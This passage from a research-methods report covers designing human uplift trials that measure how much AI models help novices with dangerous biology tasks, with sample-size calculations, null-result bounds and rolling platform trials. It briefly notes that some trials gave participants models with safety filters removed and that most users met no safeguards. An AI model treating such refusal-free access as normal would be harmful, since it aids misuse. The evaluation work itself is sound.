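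A task can leak through a participant's post online, a published paper or conversations that the model's developer stores. If the answer enters a model's training data, the model arm may do better on this task than it would on a new one, and the trial will then overstate uplift. The control arm can also find an answer posted on an ordinary website, in which case the trial may understate uplift. Leaks matter most for written tasks, because a laboratory participant who has read the solution still has to carry it out, and instructions for many standard techniques were already online.

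A library should keep some versions sealed until the day of a trial, record who has seen each one and retire any version that leaks. Developers should agree not to train on participants' conversations. They could also have the new model attempt each version alone before the trial, since reproducing an obscure detail exactly would suggest that the model had seen that version before.

Other tasks become less useful because people get better at them. In Active Site's trial, 55% of the control arm completed the cell-growing task without AI, so AI could have raised the pass rate by at most 45 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making a task harder by allowing less time or leaving out some supplies, which is quicker than searching for a new task. But results from the altered task are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

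#### Pilots with AI agents

Researchers can use AI agents to test a written protocol before any people take part. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published study into a computer program and runs it with language models in place of participants. The tool extracts the materials, procedure and planned analysis from the paper, links each detail to its source and flags anything missing or contradictory. A researcher corrects this description before the tool writes the program.

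Twelve social scientists each used it to rebuild a study they knew. They reviewed 98 flagged problems in total, about eight per study, which suggests that a published method can leave a lot unclear to someone trying to repeat it. A team could use the same check on a master protocol to find gaps that two laboratories might fill differently.

The tool works for studies that only give people information and collect their answers, so it would suit a written uplift trial much better than laboratory work. Liu and colleagues stress that the simulated results cannot replace evidence from people, so the team would still need human volunteers to set the pass mark.

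### Registration and protocol standards

Registering a trial means recording its plan, with a date, before the results are known. This keeps a team from changing its main outcome after seeing which one looks best. Active Site registered its trial before participants started. It registered its detailed statistical plan during the trial, before anyone had seen the results by arm.

A team running a series of trials could register the master protocol once and add a short entry for each new trial, giving the model version, number of participants and dates. Some registries let researchers keep an entry private at first, so a developer could register a trial of a secret model without announcing it. The entry should become public on a set date even if the results do not. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with practitioners, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for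 commercial or security reasons. A public register would at least show that such trials had taken place.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends registering the full protocol, reporting every departure from it and choosing a single main outcome in advance. It also recommends pilots, ethics review and consent forms that explain what the researchers will record. Older medical standards cover much of this but generally assume that the treatment stays the same throughout the trial, although SPIRIT-AI, a standard for medical AI trial protocols, requires a plan for handling model updates.

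Two of the recommendations fit misuse trials badly. One is to publish all the study materials, which would ruin a sealed task bank and might spread hazardous details. A team could instead give the materials to an independent checker, who would confirm publicly that they matched the registered plan. The other is to offer the control group access to the AI afterwards, out of fairness. That makes sense for a study of office work, but a team should not hand out a model whose refusals it has removed. It could offer the public version instead.

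The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that following them improves research, and they call for expert review and pilot tests before anyone relies on them for policy. They also acknowledge that some teams will struggle to meet the requirements, but offer no lighter version because a weakness in one area can undermine the rest. A master protocol would help these teams, since they could meet most of the requirements once and reuse the work.

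### Whether standing approval weakens scrutiny

Critics can fairly object that a board approving a plan for future models does not know what it is approving. Each new model may differ only slightly from the last, and a single reviewer who sees one amendment at a time may never consider how much the models have changed since the first. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because the developer wants a quick answer and may be paying the board. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office sent commercial boards a proposal for an invented surgical product with obvious safety problems. Two boards rejected it, but a third approved it.

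The simplest safeguard is for approval to expire after a year or six trials, whichever comes first. The full board would then compare the latest trial with the plan it originally approved. The board needs to make this expiry a condition of approval, because the revised Common Rule no longer requires annual review of many low-risk studies. The board could also recruit a member who understands AI models and has no financial tie to the developers. Publishing a log of amendments, with sensitive details removed, would let outsiders see whether reviewers had ever questioned or refused one.

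Standing approval could even improve scrutiny, because the board has time to question the plan and consult outside experts without the pressure to approve it that comes with first seeing a trial ten days before a release. The benefit depends on the triggers for full review being specific enough that the developer cannot argue that they don't apply.

None of these safeguards binds a company that isn't required to use an ethics board. A privately funded team that dislikes a board's decision can often go to another board or run the trial without approval. Funders could prevent this by paying only if the original board approves, and outside laboratories could refuse to take part without that approval. Neither measure would constrain a developer running a trial in-house with its own money.

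## Statistical power and validity in short, small trials

Preparation can make a trial faster, but trials short enough to finish before a release also tend to be small and simple. With few participants, chance can hide a real effect or exaggerate a weak one. Small trials have less statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. A simple task may also make a trial less valid, meaning that its result is less informative about the danger the developer is worried about.

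### How many people a trial needs

To plan a trial with a pass-or-fail outcome, a team has to guess the pass rate in each arm and decide how large a risk of error it will accept. The usual approximation for n, the number of people needed in each arm, is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected pass rates in the control and model arms. A stricter limit on false positives raises z₁, and higher target power raises z₂.

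Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial around a one-sided 5% test and 90% power. A one-sided test looks only for improvement, and at 5% the team would wrongly report uplift one time in 20 if AI made no difference. These choices set z₁ at 1.645 and z₂ at 1.282. Pilot work had suggested pass rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so the calculation runs:

- (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.57
- 0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596 = 0.393
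- (0.404 − 0.188)² = 0.0467
- n = 8.57 × 0.393 ÷ 0.0467 ≈ 72

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 75, which was the planned number. The team recruited 153 people in all, which would have been enough if the guesses had been right.

The team assumed that 53% of the control arm would pass the cell-growing task, and 55% did. It also assumed pass rates of 58.5% and 42% for the other two tasks in the core sequence, but far fewer participants passed them. Only 6.6% of the control arm completed all three tasks. The table shows how the required sample size changes with the assumed pass rates.

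| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| Median forecast before the results | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| Observed control rate, 15-point rise | 6.6% | 21.6% | 88 |
| Observed control rate, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |

Doubling a low completion rate is hard to detect because the absolute difference is small. The last row implies about 700 people in total, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. With 76 people in each arm, the trial had 90% power only if AI raised the completion rate to about 23%.

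Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power afterwards, using the control arm's actual completion rate of 6.6%. The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so these ratios correspond to completion rates of 12.4% and 17.5%. If AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three. Statisticians often distrust power calculations made after a trial, because a calculation based on the observed effect only restates the result. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by taking only the control rate from the data and choosing the effect sizes themselves.

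Dropouts also reduce power by more than their number suggests. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. This keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, but if 16% of each arm is automatically counted as failing, the difference between the arms shrinks by 16%, and the team needs about 40% more people to detect it. Short trials lose fewer people, which is one of their few statistical advantages.

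### Trials that fit a release window

Anthropic's virology trial for Mythos Preview, with six people in the control arm and twelve using the new model, compared average scores rather than pass rates. For scores, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the calculation is:

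(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/6 + 1/12) = 1.4 standard deviations

That is a very large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the model would have to outscore about 92% of the people without it. Allowing for the extra uncertainty in such small groups brings the required effect closer to 1.5 standard deviations.

Anthropic found a significant difference, so the model probably helped, but the size of the benefit is less certain. In an ordinary test with groups of six and twelve people, a difference has to reach about 1.1 standard deviations to be significant. If the true benefit were half a standard deviation, most trials of this size would not find a significant benefit, and any significant benefit they did find would be at least twice the true one. Because of this exaggeration, which researchers call the winner's curse, a developer shouldn't compare the sizes of significant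 effects from different small trials.

Even if Anthropic had recruited an unlimited number of people to use the model, differences of less than about 1.1 standard deviations would have been hard to detect with only six controls. The comparison with the ten people who used Opus 4.6 had slightly better power than the actual comparison with the controls, but could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Anthropic did not describe the difference in the Opus 4.6 comparison as significant.

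A trial needs about 63 people in each arm, or about 126 in total, to detect a benefit of half a standard deviation. That is seven times as many as the 18 people in Anthropic's comparison with the control arm.

### What a null result can rule out

If the difference between a trial's arms is not statistically significant, chance could explain it. The model may give no help, or the trial may have had too few people to detect the help it gives. This matters more for an uplift trial than for a drug trial. A drug company cannot sell a drug if its trial was too small to show a benefit, but a developer whose uplift trial was too small to show a danger may treat the result as a reason to release the model.

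A safety decision therefore needs an upper bound, the largest uplift that is plausible given the data. This bound is simplest to calculate when nobody succeeds, as in another Mythos Preview trial, where none of the ten participants produced a plan that met Anthropic's bar. If each person had a 26% chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in 20, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the trial therefore cannot rule out success rates up to about 26%. The next table gives the same bound for other numbers of participants.

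| Participants, none successful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These bounds assume that participants succeed or fail independently, that the graders judge correctly, and that real attackers would do no better than the participants. The true rate may be far below the bounds. But a developer that considers a 5% success rate unacceptable needs at least 59 participants to rule it out, even if all of them fail.

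An upper bound on the success rate of people using the model is also an upper bound on uplift in percentage points, because the success rate without the model can't be below zero. A trial without a control arm can therefore offer some reassurance if almost everyone fails. Once more people succeed, the developer needs a control arm to tell how much of that success is due to the model.

Active Site's null result is more reassuring in percentage points than as a ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from roughly −10 to +7 points, which is strong evidence against the 21.6-point rise the team had planned for. But the model arm's success rate could still have been up to 2.6 times the control arm's. The result can therefore reassure a developer asking whether AI turns most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a doubling of the small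 number who succeed.

#### Choosing the margin in advance

A team can design a trial to show that a model provides no important uplift. The team first chooses a margin, the smallest uplift that would change the decision. It concludes that the model's uplift is below the margin only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering equivalence testing, a closely related method, when researchers expect little or no effect.

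The number of people needed depends mainly on the margin, which is the smallest rise the trial aims to rule out. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of people. Suppose that 6.6% of people complete a task with or without AI, and the team wants a 90% chance of reaching the correct conclusion with a one-sided 5% test. Ruling out a 10-point rise then takes about 106 people per arm, and ruling out a 5-point rise takes about 420.

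This gives a developer an incentive to choose a generous margin. As a safeguard, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and why and when they chose those scores. For full marks, they must also disclose whether they registered their interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

One of the standard's hypothetical examples treats novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points as one of five warning signs. If 20% of people passed in both arms, a team could rule out a rise that large with only about 30 people per arm. But a model that raised the pass rate from 20% to 45% would stay below the threshold while more than doubling the number of people who succeed. A developer should justify the threshold by the harm that extra successes could cause before calculating how many participants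 it can afford to recruit.

### Getting more from each participant

A team that cannot recruit hundreds of people can try to learn more from each participant, but every method of doing so adds an assumption or changes what the trial measures.

#### Graded scores

Recording only whether participants pass discards information, because someone who nearly succeeds counts the same as someone who never starts. If performance follows a bell curve and AI improves everyone's score by the same amount, doubling the pass rate from 6.6% to 13.2% corresponds to a gain of about 0.39 standard deviations. Detecting that gain would take about 113 people per arm when comparing scores, instead of 350 when comparing pass rates.

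The saving is real only if a better score means that people are closer to success. In Anthropic's virology trial, people with Mythos Preview averaged fewer critical failures, but a single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, and nobody wrote a complete protocol. The average score shows that the model improved people's plans, but not that any of those plans would have worked.

#### Milestones and separate segments

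A team can also measure how far each participant gets. Active Site registered a milestone for each task in advance, such as completing one round of cell growth when full success required three. More people in the model arm reached the milestone on every task except virus production, where slightly fewer did. But the milestones came late in each procedure, so they provided little information about people who got stuck early.

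Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into smaller steps and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The control arm did better on only one step, the last in the DNA-assembly task. AI may have helped people start that task without helping them finish it, which a measure based on progress alone would not have shown.

The separate segments that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend give the team a result from every participant at every stage, but they also keep mistakes in one stage from affecting the next. Someone who can complete each segment with fresh materials may still be unable to complete the whole procedure.

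#### Pooling tasks

Combining several tasks in one statistical model can reduce uncertainty if AI has similar effects on them. In Active Site's raw results for the three-task sequence, the AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's. In the pooled analysis, the ratio was 1.32. The estimate changed direction because the pooled analysis also included other results, such as those from the cell-growing task, where AI appeared to help.

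Pooling raised the lower limit of the 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.69 and lowered the upper limit from 2.62 to 2.35. The two intervals are not strictly equivalent, because the pooled analysis is Bayesian and combines the data with prior assumptions, but pooling still did little to reduce the upper limit, which matters most for safety.

Testing the tasks one by one creates a different problem, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team runs four independent tests at the 5% level and AI has no effect on any of the tasks, it has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this, arguing that each task measures a distinct skill. That is defensible when the team reports all the results, but a developer shouldn't treat one significant result out of four as if it came from the only task tested.

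#### Comparing people with themselves

In a crossover trial, each participant does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the variation caused by differences in ability. The number of participants, relative to a trial with two separate arms, is:

(1 − r) ÷ 2

Here r is the correlation between a person's two scores. If r is 0.6, a crossover needs a fifth as many people as a trial with separate arms, so detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation would take about 25 participants instead of 126. Total working time falls less, to 40%, because each person does two tasks. This also doubles the time each person takes, which could be a problem in a short release window.

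The calculation holds only if nothing carries over from one task to the next. Suppose AI raises scores by 10 points, but people who use it on the first task learn something that raises their score on the second by 4. Their scores with and without AI will differ by only 6 points. People who start without AI will differ by the full 10, so the trial's average uplift will be 8. Random ordering cancels out ordinary practice that helps both groups equally, but not what people learn from the model, so the trial makes the model look safer than it is.

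Crossovers suit short written tasks on unrelated subjects. They are a poor choice for a laboratory trial with novices, because participants gain laboratory experience during the first task and are no longer novices for the second. The team also needs two tasks of similar difficulty, or it must swap the tasks between the AI and no-AI conditions so that the difference in difficulty cancels out.

Giving each person many tasks increases power further, but it can't replace recruiting more people. Suppose ten participants complete so many tasks that the team knows exactly how much AI helps each of them. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% interval for the average benefit in the wider population still extends about 11 points either way.

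#### Testing ability beforehand

A less risky method is to measure participants' relevant ability before the trial and adjust for it in the analysis. In Active Site's control arm, participants who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to pass the cell-growing task. If a pre-trial test score correlates at 0.5 with the final score, adjusting for it cuts the number of participants needed by a quarter. The team only has to choose the adjustment before seeing the results.

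### What short computer-based tasks leave out

Practitioners seem to worry more about validity than about sample size. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves the statistical category out of its framework for sorting practitioners' problems, because the interviewees' concerns were about defining effects, establishing their causes and generalising from them. One interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, questioned whether the environments given to stand-in attackers were realistic enough. If they were not, a larger sample would only give a more precise measure of performance on an unrealistic task.

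Two studies with models from the same period show how much the choice of task can matter. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) describes a study by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio. It covered eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI over two months, and two people typically attempted each of the shorter questions. Another 47 people with a technical background usually did one long task each, with or without AI.

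| | Scale AI and SecureBio | Active Site |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours in all |
| Success without AI | About 5% of answers | 6.6% of people |
| Success with AI | About 17% of answers | 5.2% of people |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.8 (0.2 to 3.0) |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. On troubleshooting questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 0.277, novices without it scored 0.051, and experts with only the internet scored 0.222. Novices with AI also outscored the experts on two of the three other question sets with expert scores.

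The uncertainty intervals for the two odds ratios in the table overlap slightly, so chance may explain part of the gap. On Active Site's cell-growing task, where AI seemed to help most, the odds ratio was about 1.8, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.5. That estimate is still well below 4.16, but the evidence doesn't exclude a similar effect.

The kind of work probably explains much of the rest. A novice can copy a correct answer from a model into a form, but has to carry out laboratory advice by hand. Participants in both arms of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, because Active Site's participants had models without safety filters and nearly 90% of the AI users in the computer-based study gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

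In the computer-based study, the longest of the eight exercise sets, with a 13-hour limit, was the only one on which AI made no clear difference. People with AI scored 0.534, compared with 0.582 for people without it. A mistake in the instructions left out part of one question. The researchers had also given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed AI's advantage in finding information. If they are right, much of the uplift in the study's headline result may have come from finding knowledge rather than applying it.

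Other features of the design could have affected the size of the estimate. The ten people who answered the shorter questions switched conditions in a fixed pattern, not at random, and could carry knowledge from one question to the next. Some participants had experience of evaluating AI models, so they may have got more from the models than an ordinary novice would. The researchers could not completely rule out secret AI use in the control condition, although paying those participants by the hour removed most of the incentive.

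#### How a time limit changes the result

A short trial measures how quickly people can do a task as well as whether they can do it. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. If the trial had stopped halfway, the gap in pass rates might have been wider, because more of the control arm would have run out of time, a limit that a determined attacker may not face.

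On computer-based tasks, a shorter limit could have the opposite effect. Participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study gave their best answer so far every 30 minutes. On most sets of questions, scores rose over time for people with AI but hardly changed for people without it, so stopping early would have reduced the measured uplift. Because a short trial may err in either direction, a team can record progress at regular intervals to see how the gap develops.

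Participants' opinions of AI also changed during Active Site's trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the model arm became less convinced that AI was helping, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. A two-day trial would capture only people's early confidence and miss whatever they learn about when not to trust the model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* advises teams to state these limits openly. It also reports interviews with people who had run uplift studies, many of whom considered written tasks "highly dubious as a proxy for realistic threat pathways". That judgment seems too harsh to apply to every use of written tasks. Someone who cannot find or choose a workable method will probably fail in the laboratory as well, so a lack of uplift on a hard written task is some evidence against practical uplift. This evidence is weaker if the model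 would mainly help with practical troubleshooting, for example by examining photographs of a failed experiment. Large uplift on a written task shows that AI has lowered one barrier, but not how many people would then get past the practical ones.

### Whether a small trial should aim for statistical power

The ten-person Los Alamos pilot was too small for a meaningful statistical test. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about 26% of the time. With groups this size, the gap would have to be at least four people to be significant in a one-sided 5% test.

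The outcome also depends on what counts as success. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had completed the procedure. When the laboratory tested their samples for the harmless protein that their bacteria were supposed to produce, one sample from each group failed. That left three confirmed successes with AI and two without, so a change in one person's result could remove the difference.

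Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests, because they believe people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, uplift is too hard to measure, and no current decision depends on a single yes-or-no answer. They think a study should instead record in detail what people do, including every mistake at every stage, and give these observations as much weight as the numbers.

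In the team's early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the AI kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that did not exist on the equipment. The team inferred that AI is weak at advising on specific equipment, and that having it refuse to give such advice might be a useful safeguard. Observing only a few volunteers was enough to suggest this idea, which a comparison of pass rates would not have done.

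The case against statistical power is less convincing as a general rule. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and trials should still measure uncertainty. Some developers also use thresholds to make decisions. Anthropic, for example, set one for the average number of critical failures in its virology trial. When a developer uses an average this way, readers need to know how much chance could have affected it.

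The Los Alamos team's rule of thumb for sample size has a similar weakness. The team divides one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the rule calls for at least 100 people with AI, because the team reasons that the study should detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But if 1% of people would succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including any successes. If all 100 failed, the true rate could still be 3%.

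*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes almost the opposite position. It recommends a power analysis before every trial and a significance threshold of 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%, for new claims about AI's effects. When earlier studies offer no better guide, it advises planning for an effect of only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.5% threshold with 80% power takes about 170 to 300 people per arm. With 110 people, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, split equally between two arms, a trial can detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more at the same threshold and power.

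The stricter 0.5% threshold makes sense for a claim that AI improves productivity, where a false positive could lead people to waste money. For misuse, missing a real danger is often the worse mistake, and lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.5% with the same number of participants makes that mistake more likely. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications, which might cover later trials under a master protocol. A misuse trial could also keep the 5% threshold for raising an alarm and require a tight upper bound on the effect before anyone treats the result as reassuring.

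In practice the two positions are compatible. The guidelines also recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect arises, and Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that a larger study is better, other things being equal. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that small uplift studies can be valuable, but that teams should be clear about what their study does and does not have the power to show. A team running a ten-person trial could then report its observations in detail and give an upper bound for the success rate, without presenting the lack of a significant result as evidence of safety.

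Giving up power does not necessarily make a trial faster, because someone still has to read the logs, and this can take longer than the statistical analysis. The re-examination of Active Site's chats and notebooks came out more than a year after the last session. STREAM asks developers to report how long their staff had to consider test results before a release. For a trial that relies mainly on observation, readers could use that figure to tell whether anyone had time to read the evidence.

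## Rolling trials that add each new model as an arm

Small trials run short of participants partly because each one has to recruit its own control arm. A rolling trial stays open after the first result and adds each new model as a separate arm, so many models share one control arm. In a footnote to his essay for METR, Righetti suggests that researchers could run a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out, if policymakers ever needed constant evidence. He doesn't work out a design, but medical researchers have developed one for testing drugs, called a platform trial.

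### How the design works

1. The team opens a control arm and one arm for each model it wants to test.
2. New participants start in small groups, perhaps every week. A computer assigns each person at random to one of the arms open that day.
3. When a new model arrives, the team freezes a version of it and includes it in the draw from the next group onwards. Nobody already in the trial switches to it.
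4. A model's arm closes to newcomers when it is full, when an early result settles the question, or when the developer withdraws the model. People already in the arm finish their sessions if they still can.
5. The control arm stays open throughout.
6. On dates set in advance, an independent committee examines the results so far, which statisticians call an interim analysis, and decides whether to close any arm early.
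7. The team compares each model with its concurrent controls, the control participants who joined while that model's arm was open.

A new model then has to wait only for the next group of participants, provided the ethics approval already covers it.

Participants should consent to every arm they might enter before they are randomized. FDA's draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) explains that if people learn which drug they might get before deciding whether to take part, those who accept one drug may differ from those who accept another, and the shared controls may match neither group. In an uplift trial, someone might drop out after learning that they were assigned last year's model. The team could reduce this risk by putting all the models behind the same plain interface, although control participants would still know that they had no AI.

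### What medical trials can teach

REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, shows how long a platform trial can last. Researchers began developing it in 2014 and registered it in April 2016, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that the trial has since recruited more than 13,000 patients at over 300 hospitals. When covid-19 appeared, the researchers activated a pandemic mode they had built into it.

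REMAP-CAP has domains, each covering one area of treatment. *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* explains that the options within a domain are mutually exclusive and include a control. Nearly half of the patients have entered more than one domain, so the same person can help answer several questions. An uplift trial could copy this by randomly assigning people to a model and, in a separate draw, to a short or long course in using AI. The trial would then use the same participants to measure how much each model helps and whether the longer course increases that help.

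Some of REMAP-CAP's advantages would not apply to uplift trials. Like RECOVERY, it can enrol hospital patients during their ordinary care, whereas an uplift team has to find and pay every participant. REMAP-CAP can also change the odds of being assigned to each arm as results come in, so that more patients get the treatments that seem to work better. Participants in a misuse trial gain no medical benefit from being assigned a more helpful model, so a team has little reason to accept the extra complexity.

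A platform also needs a steady supply of things to test. Precision Promise, a platform trial for pancreatic cancer, attracted only two drugs between 2020 and 2024, and neither showed a benefit. An uplift platform would depend on developers giving access voluntarily, and they may not want their models ranked against a competitor's.

Regulators are still working out the rules for these designs. The FDA's revised guidance, published in June 2026, is a draft and would not be binding even when final. In Europe, EMA's *Concept paper on platform trials* (2022) called for a fuller paper to help researchers plan such trials. Neither document covers AI, but platform trials of AI models raise much the same statistical problems.

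### Updating an arm and opening a new one

Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial added new models while it was running, so it looks like a rolling trial. Hong and colleagues gave the model arm access to GPT-5 on 7 August (day 28 of 39) and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August (day 35), so participants could use GPT-5 in the last 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 in the last five.

But the team added the new models to an existing arm instead of opening a new one. It had randomized all 153 participants once, before the first session, and everyone in the model arm got each new model on the same day, alongside the old ones. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison between the arms can stay fair after a change like this, because it affects everyone in the model arm equally.

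But no comparison within the trial can show how much GPT-5 itself helps. By 7 August participants had six weeks of practice, so comparing their progress before and after that date would mix the new model's effect with that of experience. Comparing people who used GPT-5 with people who kept to older models would not work either, because participants chose which models to use.

To measure GPT-5 separately, the team would have needed to recruit more novices, randomly assign them to GPT-5 or to the internet alone, and run all 39 sessions with them. If the team had started on 7 August, it would have finished in early October. Without recruiting anyone new, the team could have randomly given GPT-5 to only half of the 77 people in the model arm. That would have measured what a new model adds for people who had already completed 27 sessions, but it could have detected only a very large effect.

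None of the other AI trials described so far was a true rolling trial either. Anthropic used the same virology task to test successive models, but with separate groups of people. The persuasion study run through Prolific covered 19 models in nine weeks, which is closer to a large trial of many models at once. A developer may have run a rolling trial privately.

### What a shared control arm saves

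Suppose a team wants to test four models with 75 people per arm. Four separate trials, each with its own control arm, need 600 people. If all four models are ready at once, a single trial with four model arms and one shared control arm gives the same precision with 375.

The team can save more by making the control arm larger than the others, because every comparison uses it. The FDA's guidance includes the derivation. If N people take part, k is the number of models and p is the share of people in the control arm, then the variance of each comparison (a measure of its uncertainty) is proportional to:

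k ÷ [N(1 − p)] + 1 ÷ (Np)

This is smallest when p = 1 ÷ (1 + √k), which means √k controls for every person in a single model arm. With four models, the control arm should be twice the size of each model arm. The number of people per model, n, then follows from matching the precision of the separate trials:

- separate trials: 1/75 + 1/75 = 0.0267
- shared trial: 1/n + 1/(2n) = 1.5/n
- n = 1.5 ÷ 0.0267 ≈ 56

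The trial needs about 56 people for each model and 113 controls, or about 338 in all. The saving grows with the number of models.

| Models ready at once | Separate trials | One trial with shared controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 people | 219 people |
| 3 | 450 people | 280 people |
| 4 | 600 people | 338 people |
| 6 | 900 people | 446 people |

These figures assume that results vary equally within every arm and that every model is available for the whole trial. In practice, a developer releases its flagship models about ten weeks apart. If each arm fills before the next model arrives, no two models share a control participant, so each needs 75 controls of its own and the total returns to 600.

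Arms have to overlap for the team to save anything. In the next example, models A to D arrive ten weeks apart and each arm stays open for 20 weeks.

| Ten-week period | Control | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 32 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 45 | 32 | 32 | – | – |
| 3 | 45 | – | 32 | 32 | – |
| 4 | 45 | – | – | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 45 | – | – | – | 32 |
| **Total** | **225** | **64** | **64** | **64** | **64** |

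Each model has 64 participants and 90 concurrent controls, which gives about the same precision as 75 people in each group. The trial needs 481 people, a fifth fewer than four separate trials would need. Model D's arm can't be compared with the 135 controls from the first three periods, because they joined before it opened.

The overlap also delays results. In a laboratory trial, an arm takes 20 weeks to fill, the last people to join then need eight weeks of sessions, and grading and analysis take two more. The final result arrives after 30 weeks, just as the third successor comes out. A fully prepared stand-alone trial starts everyone at once and takes 11 weeks. A rolling laboratory trial of one developer's models therefore needs fewer participants but takes longer. A written trial avoids the eight weeks of sessions, but its arms still take 20 weeks to fill at this rate.

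Testing models from several developers makes trial arms overlap without slowing recruitment. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 between 1 and 22 September 2026. A team that had all three models ready to test at the same time could have tested them with 280 people instead of 450.

The permanent control arm costs money even when few model arms are open. Enrolling 45 people every ten weeks would require about 234 people a year. Their wages alone would come to roughly $960,000 a year if each person worked 156 hours at Active Site's 2026 rate.

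### Old controls and drift

A team could recover more of the saving by also using its old controls. If model D were compared with all 225 control participants in the example, its arm could shrink from 64 people to 45 with no loss of precision. Statisticians call the earlier participants non-concurrent controls. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2026) note in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* that these controls are attractive because they can increase a trial's power.

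Comparing a new model with early controls can mislead because of drift, a change over time in how well people do without the model. Suppose 6.6% of the early controls complete the tasks, as in Active Site's trial, and a year later 15% of people with a new model do. The uplift appears to be 8.4 percentage points. But in the meantime, people may have learned useful things from AI, or better instructions may have appeared online. If 11% of today's controls would complete the tasks, the uplift is only 4 points, and the team has exaggerated the model's effect and may have raised a false alarm.

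Drift can also make a model look safer than it is. If students come to rely on AI so heavily that they struggle without it, the control arm's completion rate might fall to 3%. If 10% of people succeed with a new model, its uplift would then be 7 percentage points, but a comparison with the old controls would give only 3.4.

The team probably wouldn't notice if the completion rate among controls changed from 6.6% to 11%. In groups of 75, that is the difference between five people and eight, and chance alone often produces a gap that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the team would need about 650 controls in each period, which is more people than the whole trial has.

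### Three remedies and what they assume

#### Using concurrent controls only

The FDA recommends comparing each drug only with people who joined at the same time and could have received it. Trial statistician Viele (2026), in the commentary *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, reduces this to the rule that an arm's control group should contain only people who could have been randomly assigned to that arm.

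In uplift trials, the rule can exclude current controls as well as old ones. Suppose a developer allows only participants who have passed a strict background check to use its unreleased model. Controls who haven't passed the check may differ from people in the model arm, so they are excluded from the comparison, even if they joined the same week. Controls at a second laboratory that doesn't have the model are excluded too.

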